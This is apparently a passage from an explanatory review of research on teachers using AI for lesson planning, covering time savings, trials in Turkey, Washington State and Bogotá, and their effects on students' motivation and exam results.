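The timetable sets how long students spend with their teacher, however quickly she prepares. If she plans a lesson in 20 minutes instead of 40, students benefit from the 20 minutes saved only when she uses them to write comments, help someone at lunch or improve another lesson, or when she comes to class less tired.

With 25 minutes a week, a teacher could give five minutes each to the five students who are most stuck, which might make a difference. Divided among 60 students, the same time is only 25 seconds each.

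Teachers report using the saved time in different ways. In the English trial, some reduced their workload, while others did more planning, marking or administration. Teachers in Gallup's 2025 survey mentioned more detailed feedback, individualised lessons, emails to parents and getting home earlier. Illingworth rightly objects that the first three are more work, but feedback and individualised lessons could help students. Teachers who spend the saved time on that work don't work shorter hours, so the 55% of UK users whose hours didn't change may include some whose students gained the most.

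Shorter hours could still help students in the long run if they keep good teachers in the job. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT* cites a review in which strategies to reduce workload were associated with better retention. The trial lasted ten weeks, which is too short to show whether saving 25 minutes a week improves retention.

Some estimates assume that all the time saved goes to pupils. *How Hands-On Training Unlocks the True Value of AI in Schools* (Bagge, 2025) summarises a project that surveyed 475 staff in two groups of English schools before and after AI training. It concludes that AI could save up to 109 hours a year, equal to a 16% increase in the time teachers spend with pupils. Over 39 weeks, that is about 2.8 hours a week, which is possible for a keen user. But 109 hours is a maximum, and the 16% is correct only if teachers spend all the saved time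 with pupils.

Utecht worries that school leaders will fill the time teachers save with new initiatives, data meetings and forms, in which case neither teachers nor students would gain anything. A school could prevent some of this by agreeing in advance what the time is for, such as a weekly half hour of help for students who are behind. The UK government will judge its £23 million trial programme for education technology partly by its effect on workload. The programme would be more informative if researchers also recorded total working hours and how teachers used the time they saved.

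If lessons get worse, students can lose overall even when all the saved time goes to them. The Turkish trial described in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) suggests that this is a real possibility.

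## Effects on students' motivation and achievement

Very few researchers have measured what happens to students when their teachers plan with AI. The best evidence comes from the trial in Turkey, where students found their courses slightly less interesting if their teacher had an AI tool. Exam results didn't change on average, but they fell among students of lower-performing teachers. Early results from a trial in Bogotá suggest positive effects instead. A study in Washington State found a link between teachers' use of AI and better reading scores, but the link is so small and uncertain that it could easily be due to chance.

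### How the Turkish trial worked

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026), in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, report a ten-week experiment in spring 2025 in a chain of private middle and high schools. Their analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools.

Teachers in the same department often share materials, so the researchers randomly assigned 85 whole departments to three groups. One group taught as usual, another got an AI tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the third got the same tool plus weekly emails showing teachers their own usage figures to encourage them to keep using it.

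*The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a 2026 commentary by a former Spanish teacher in Australia, describes the tool used in the trial. Like Claude for Teachers and Aila, it was a grounded tool, and it drew on a database of materials from Turkey's official curriculum. It had ready-made options for planning, homework, exams, misconceptions, differentiation, feedback and messages to families or colleagues. Teachers got an hour of training. The trial therefore tested a tool better suited to school than plain ChatGPT, though it ran on a model that is now old.

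An outside body administered the exams, so a strict or generous teacher could not affect the results. Students also rated how enjoyable, interesting and important each course was. These ratings measure intrinsic motivation, the desire to study something for its own sake and not for a grade. Separate questions covered students' confidence in their abilities.

Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning* (2026) describes the same trial as larger, with more than 500 teachers and about 14,000 students in 24 schools. The student figure is probably a misreading, because the analysis had about 14,000 combinations of a student and a course, or five per student. The teacher and school figures may include everyone the researchers originally assigned. If so, the analysis leaves out most of the teachers. This would do little harm if the chain's primary schools had no suitable exam, but the results could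 be misleading if teachers who disliked the tool had dropped out.

### What changed for students

The table compares students whose teachers had the tool with students whose teachers did not. The percentiles show where a student in the middle of the comparison group would rank after a change of the size shown.

| Outcome | Students | Effect | From the 50th percentile to about the |
|---|---|---|---|
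| Intrinsic motivation | All | −0.11 SD | 46th |
| Exam results | All | No significant change | – |
| Exam results | Those of lower-performing teachers | −0.129 SD | 45th |
| Confidence | Those of lower-performing teachers | −0.183 SD | 43rd |

Confidence also fell slightly among all students, but Kirschner notes that this average effect was less certain.

The loss of motivation is small. If students rated their courses on a five-point scale with an SD of one point, a fall of 0.11 SD would be equivalent to one student in nine rating the course a point lower and the rest not changing their ratings. A teacher probably wouldn't notice that in her own class. The loss could still matter if it lasted, because students who find a subject dull may drop it when they get the choice, but ten weeks is too short to tell whether it would last.

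Most students probably took some courses with the tool and some without, since the researchers assigned departments, not students. That makes it less likely that one group had keener students. It also means the trial can't show what would happen if every teacher in a school used the tool. Students may have rated some courses lower because they compared them with others, in which case the effect would shrink if all courses were alike. Or a whole timetable of courses that use the tool could be more tiring than one or two.

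The researchers did not measure motivation before the trial, so the departments with the tool could have been a little less popular with students from the start. Random assignment makes a large gap unlikely, and the statistical tests allow for small ones, but surveying students beforehand would have made the estimate more precise.

### Exams near the ceiling

The unchanged exam average is limited evidence that teachers' use of chatbots does not harm learning. *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* (Pedro, 2026) reports that scores were already remarkably high in both groups. An exam cannot show improvement in students who already get nearly everything right, and those students can lose some understanding before they lose marks. A harder exam might have shown a gain, a loss or no change.

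The exam's ceiling also makes it harder to interpret the difference between stronger and weaker teachers. Kirschner reports no reliable harm, and perhaps a small benefit, among students of stronger teachers. But if those students scored near the top of the scale, their scores could not have changed much in either direction, while the scores of weaker teachers' students could have fallen. The ceiling could therefore explain part of the difference. It can't easily explain the loss of confidence, which the researchers measured with a survey.

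The harm to students of lower-performing teachers, 0.129 SD, would be about two points on an exam with an average of 60 and an SD of 15. The researchers classified teachers by how their students had done before the trial, compared with the students of other teachers in the same department, so a good teacher with a difficult class could end up in the lower group. The harm may therefore be partly due to weaker students perhaps needing more help than a generic worksheet gives them, and not only to weaker teaching.

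Kirschner thinks the result is worst for poorer pupils. He argues that low-achieving students are more likely to have ineffective teachers and less likely to have tutors or well-educated parents to make up for it. This worry is reasonable, but he accepts that the trial did not measure family income, and it took place in a private school chain, which probably has few poor pupils.

### How teachers used the tool

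The tool's logs mostly contain short conversations in which teachers asked for materials. Only 16% of conversations were about instructional support, such as help with misconceptions, differentiation or feedback. The tool had a ready-made option for each of these, so their low use was not due to their being hard to find.

*The Classroom AI Reality Check* argues that schools should plan for how the typical teacher will use a tool, which is often not the best way to use it. A teacher who knows her curriculum well and needs something specific, such as a short listening exercise with only the words her class has learned, may get a better lesson by using AI. But a policy that assumes every teacher works this way will fall short of expectations.

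On average, teachers in the trial did not change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning. But those who had used AI most before the trial became more pessimistic, and those who had used it least became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are at first in awe of a program that answers any request instantly, and only later notice its drawbacks. That would explain the pattern, but people with strong opinions also often give more moderate answers when asked again, so some enthusiasts might have become less positive, and some sceptics more positive, without learning anything about AI.

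Sungu's experience resembles the account in the paper. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's column, quotes him on the interactive games and polls he makes with AI for his university classes. He says the first output "just looks great", but then he finds that the examples and numbers don't make sense, and fixing them takes as much time as he had hoped to save.

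### The teacher's voice

Sungu suspects that students lost interest because the materials no longer sounded like their teacher. He told Barshay that AI-generated material may be technically good enough, but it lacks the teacher's style, and uniform material is more boring. Kirschner adds that students expect their teacher's own examples, humour and stories, and may not put effort into material that the teacher hasn't thought through.

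Nobody has tested this explanation. The researchers did not observe classrooms or analyse the materials, so they can't say whether the lessons became more alike or less personal. The results fit the explanation to some extent, because accurate but bland materials could lower motivation while average exam results stayed the same. But teachers in these schools already shared materials within departments, so many students in the comparison group were also learning from worksheets that their own teacher hadn't written.

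The ratings can't establish Edutopia's claim that students can sense the difference without knowing that AI wrote the lesson. Students judged whole courses, not individual lessons, and some may have known about the tool because a teacher mentioned it or because they recognised ChatGPT's style from their own homework.

If AI use makes courses duller, heavier use should make them duller still. Edutopia quotes the paper's claim that students' motivation "scales with the intensity of their teachers' AI use". The loss was larger among students of teachers who had already used AI heavily before the trial. But those teachers chose to use it heavily, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The result is also a little strange, because a teacher who already planned most of her lessons with ChatGPT should have changed her teaching least when she got another AI tool. Perhaps heavy users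 handed over even more of their work to the new tool, which could be checked in the logs.

The weekly emails offer a better test because teachers were randomly assigned to get them. If the emails increased AI use and motivation fell further among those teachers' students, that would be good evidence that the amount of use matters. The paper's abstract gives one figure for the effect of access to the tool and doesn't separate teachers who got the emails from those who didn't.

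Motivation might also have fallen because teachers set more homework and tests, which a chatbot can write in seconds. The extra work could reduce motivation even if every worksheet reflected the teacher's personality. Counting the assignments in both groups would help to separate these two explanations. Analysing the materials would show whether they also asked less of students, as the civics lessons from Massachusetts did.

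### Uncritical use by weaker teachers

Sungu suggests that exam results were lower because weaker teachers are more likely to use the tool's output as it is, while stronger teachers treat it as a first draft and adapt it to their class. Pedro and Kirschner also think that teachers who hand over their planning stop building their own expertise. Ten weeks seems short for a teacher to lose much skill, so if handing over planning lowered the results, it was probably because teachers understood that term's lessons less well.

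Researchers could partly test Sungu's explanation by using the logs to check whether lower-performing teachers wrote fewer prompts, asked for more finished materials or requested less help with misconceptions. But the logs don't record what happened to a draft afterwards, which is central to the explanation. Since half of all conversations had no more than two prompts, stronger teachers who revised their drafts probably did much of that work outside the tool. Comparing a sample of drafts with the worksheets that students received would be a better test than analysing more logs.

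The explanation also doesn't fit the motivation results well. If stronger teachers had adapted everything carefully, their students should have kept their motivation as well as their marks. The average drop in motivation across all students could have come mostly from weaker teachers' classes, but the paper's abstract links the larger drop to heavy AI users, not to lower-performing teachers.

### Who gains and who pays

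Sungu and colleagues also describe what happened as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has interests of her own, and the principal can't easily check her work. Here the teacher is the agent, acting on behalf of her students and their parents. If AI saves her an evening but makes her course a bit duller, she gets all the benefit and her students are worse off.

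This account describes who gains and loses, but it doesn't explain why the courses got worse. It also assumes that teachers saved time. The trial measured exam results, motivation, confidence and use of the tool, but not teachers' hours. The assumption is plausible because other trials have found time savings with other tools.

Teachers on average did not come to think that AI harmed learning, so most of them probably didn't notice any drop in their students' interest. A teacher who doesn't know that her students are losing interest isn't choosing her free time over their education, and a short anonymous survey of her class each term might be enough to inform her. If teachers knew about the drop and carried on anyway, a school would need rules or incentives instead.

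### What the comparison group did

Teachers in the comparison group could still use ChatGPT or other tools, so the trial compares access to one AI tool with whatever teachers would otherwise have done. Sungu told Barshay that the results may therefore understate the risks. He is right if the harm comes from AI in general, because some students in the comparison group would have been harmed too.

But if many teachers in the comparison group used ChatGPT, the harm might instead come from something about the custom tool, such as buttons that made it too easy to order a finished worksheet. Teachers who use a general chatbot have to write their own requests, which takes a little more thought. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and a single tool in one private school chain is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI in general. Sungu doesn't think AI will ruin education. He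 concludes that access alone doesn't improve teaching, and the results support that fairly well.

### Reading scores in Washington State

*Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for Colleague AI, the platform in Liu and colleagues' analysis of teachers' messages. The study covered the platform's use in 12 school districts in Washington State from September to December 2025. Two of them supplied test scores from the beginning and middle of the school year for 12,005 students in grades 3 to 8.

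The researchers asked whether students whose teachers used the platform more had higher mid-year scores than other students who had started the year at the same level. They adjusted for attendance, disability, whether the student was learning English, the type of test and the district. In reading, each hour of teachers' AI use was associated with scores about 0.009 standard deviations higher. In maths, there was no link.

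Esbenshade and colleagues summarise the reading result as 0.025 SD for three hours of use, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st. That figure is generous, because three hours is the average only among teachers who used the platform at least once. Across all of a tested student's teachers, including those who never opened it, the average was 0.71 hours, or 43 minutes in four months. The reading difference associated with that amount of use is less than 0.01 SD.

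The link between teachers' AI use and reading scores may also be due to chance. It is significant only at the 10% level when use is measured in hours, though it reaches the usual 5% level when use is measured in messages. Both tests are probably too lenient. The published margin of error for hours almost exactly matches the one you get by treating all 11,292 students with reading scores as independent, but students who share a teacher share her AI use and everything else about her. If she is unusually good at teaching reading, 25 or more scores go up together. Allowing for this would widen the margin, and the link might no longer be significant.

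Teachers also chose whether to use the platform. Those who tried a new planning tool in the autumn may have been more energetic or better organised than their colleagues, and their students might have gained as much without it. Adjusting for students' earlier scores doesn't remove this problem, because a better teacher raises scores during the year. Esbenshade and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the result preliminary.

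The study may also have counted AI use by teachers who did not teach the subject being assessed. Each student was linked to about four teachers, and the platform's data often did not show which subject a class was for. A PE teacher's use of Colleague AI to draft emails could therefore count towards her students' exposure in reading.

Colleague AI supplied the usage data and employs five of the report's nine authors, one of whom also works at the University of Washington. These ties to the company may help explain why the report's summary calls such a small correlation an encouraging signal for AI adoption. They don't make the figures wrong, and the report publishes enough detail for readers to see the problems.

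The study doesn't contradict the Turkish trial. A link this small is practically the same as no average change in exam results, and Esbenshade and colleagues did not measure motivation.

### Lesson planning in Bogotá

The most promising results come from a trial of Shaia, an AI lesson-planning tool, in Bogotá. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (*Complementing Teachers*, 2026) are studying maths teachers of grades 6 to 9 in public schools in low-income areas. In November 2025, about three months after the trial began, they tested 2,432 students in 29 schools. Students in schools with the tool scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in schools without it.

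Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* reports that students in schools with Shaia got 34.8% of the answers right, compared with 31.6% in the other schools. The two groups had started almost level, at 31.8% and 32.1% respectively. Girls trailed boys by 1.3 percentage points in the schools with the tool and by 2.1 points in the others.

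Teachers have to do more with Shaia than with a chatbot. Before it writes a plan, the teacher describes her class, for example whether it includes recent migrants or students with disabilities. She then picks the 10 to 15 most important factors from a list of 35 and chooses a teaching strategy for each. The teachers also received more training, with a kick-off session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars instead of one hour. Most of them were also very experienced, with 20 years in the job on average.

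Any of these differences could explain why the results look better than in Turkey. Picking factors from a list makes a teacher think about her students before she sees a draft. The workshops could have improved lessons even if nobody had opened Shaia afterwards, and the trial can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool. Exam scores also had far more room to improve, since students were getting only a third of the answers right.

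The early results may also be wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 70 of 158 schools to the tool, but 15 of the 70 declined, and the organisers gave it to eight schools from the comparison group instead. Groups containing 90 schools kept the original assignment. But the 29 schools tested in November were the ones the team could reach before the school year ended, not a random sample of those 90, and some came from groups that had not kept the assignment.

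Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales checked that the 29 schools resembled the others on many characteristics, which makes bias less likely. But schools that can fit in a visit from researchers at the end of term may be better run in ways the data don't show. If more of those schools happened to have Shaia, the tool would look more effective than it is. Comparing only similar schools within the original groups gives a larger effect, about 0.4 SD, but that estimate is based on even fewer schools, so it doesn't make the result more convincing.

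It is also unclear how the tool could have worked so fast. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that teachers said their planning time, classroom organisation and lesson structure hardly changed. The gain was mostly in probability and statistics and in problem-solving. Teachers may have used better tasks within the same routine, which a survey about routines would miss. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can an AI Teaching Assistant Improve Student Learning?*, the final results are due in late 2026. They will cover a full year of use and more schools, so they deserve much more weight than the November results.

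### Help during a lesson

AI can also help while someone is teaching. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 900 online tutors and 1,800 American students. When a student got stuck on a maths problem, an AI tool suggested what the tutor might say next, such as a hint or a guiding question. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic. Among students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points.

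Weaker tutors' students gained the most, while in Turkey weaker teachers' students did worse. The tutors' tool made suggestions during sessions, and the teachers used theirs to prepare materials. A tutor has to decide at once whether a suggestion fits a confused student and sees within a minute whether it worked, but a teacher who prints a worksheet in advance may not find out until the exam. The comparison is limited because tutors work with one student at a time, and results on a short check at the end of a session are easier to influence than final exam results.

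AI may also help students by taking over slow tasks such as marking. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes a Brazilian platform that gives students instant feedback on practice essays. Students wrote more essays, had more time with their teachers and got higher scores on the national college admissions exam. Teachers seem to have spent time they saved on marking with their students. But the extra time with teachers can't explain all of the improvement, because students also got feedback they would otherwise have waited for or never received.

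Trials in which students use the chatbot themselves test something different from lesson planning, because the chatbot can respond to each student's mistakes. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, students in the Gemini group spent half of their maths lessons working in pairs with the chatbot on tasks their teachers had prepared. They gained 0.26 SD more than the other classes, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49, and students who were already good at maths gained the most. The chatbot mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave solutions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial in Turkey, found that students who had practised maths with an unrestricted version of GPT-4 did worse once they had to work without it.
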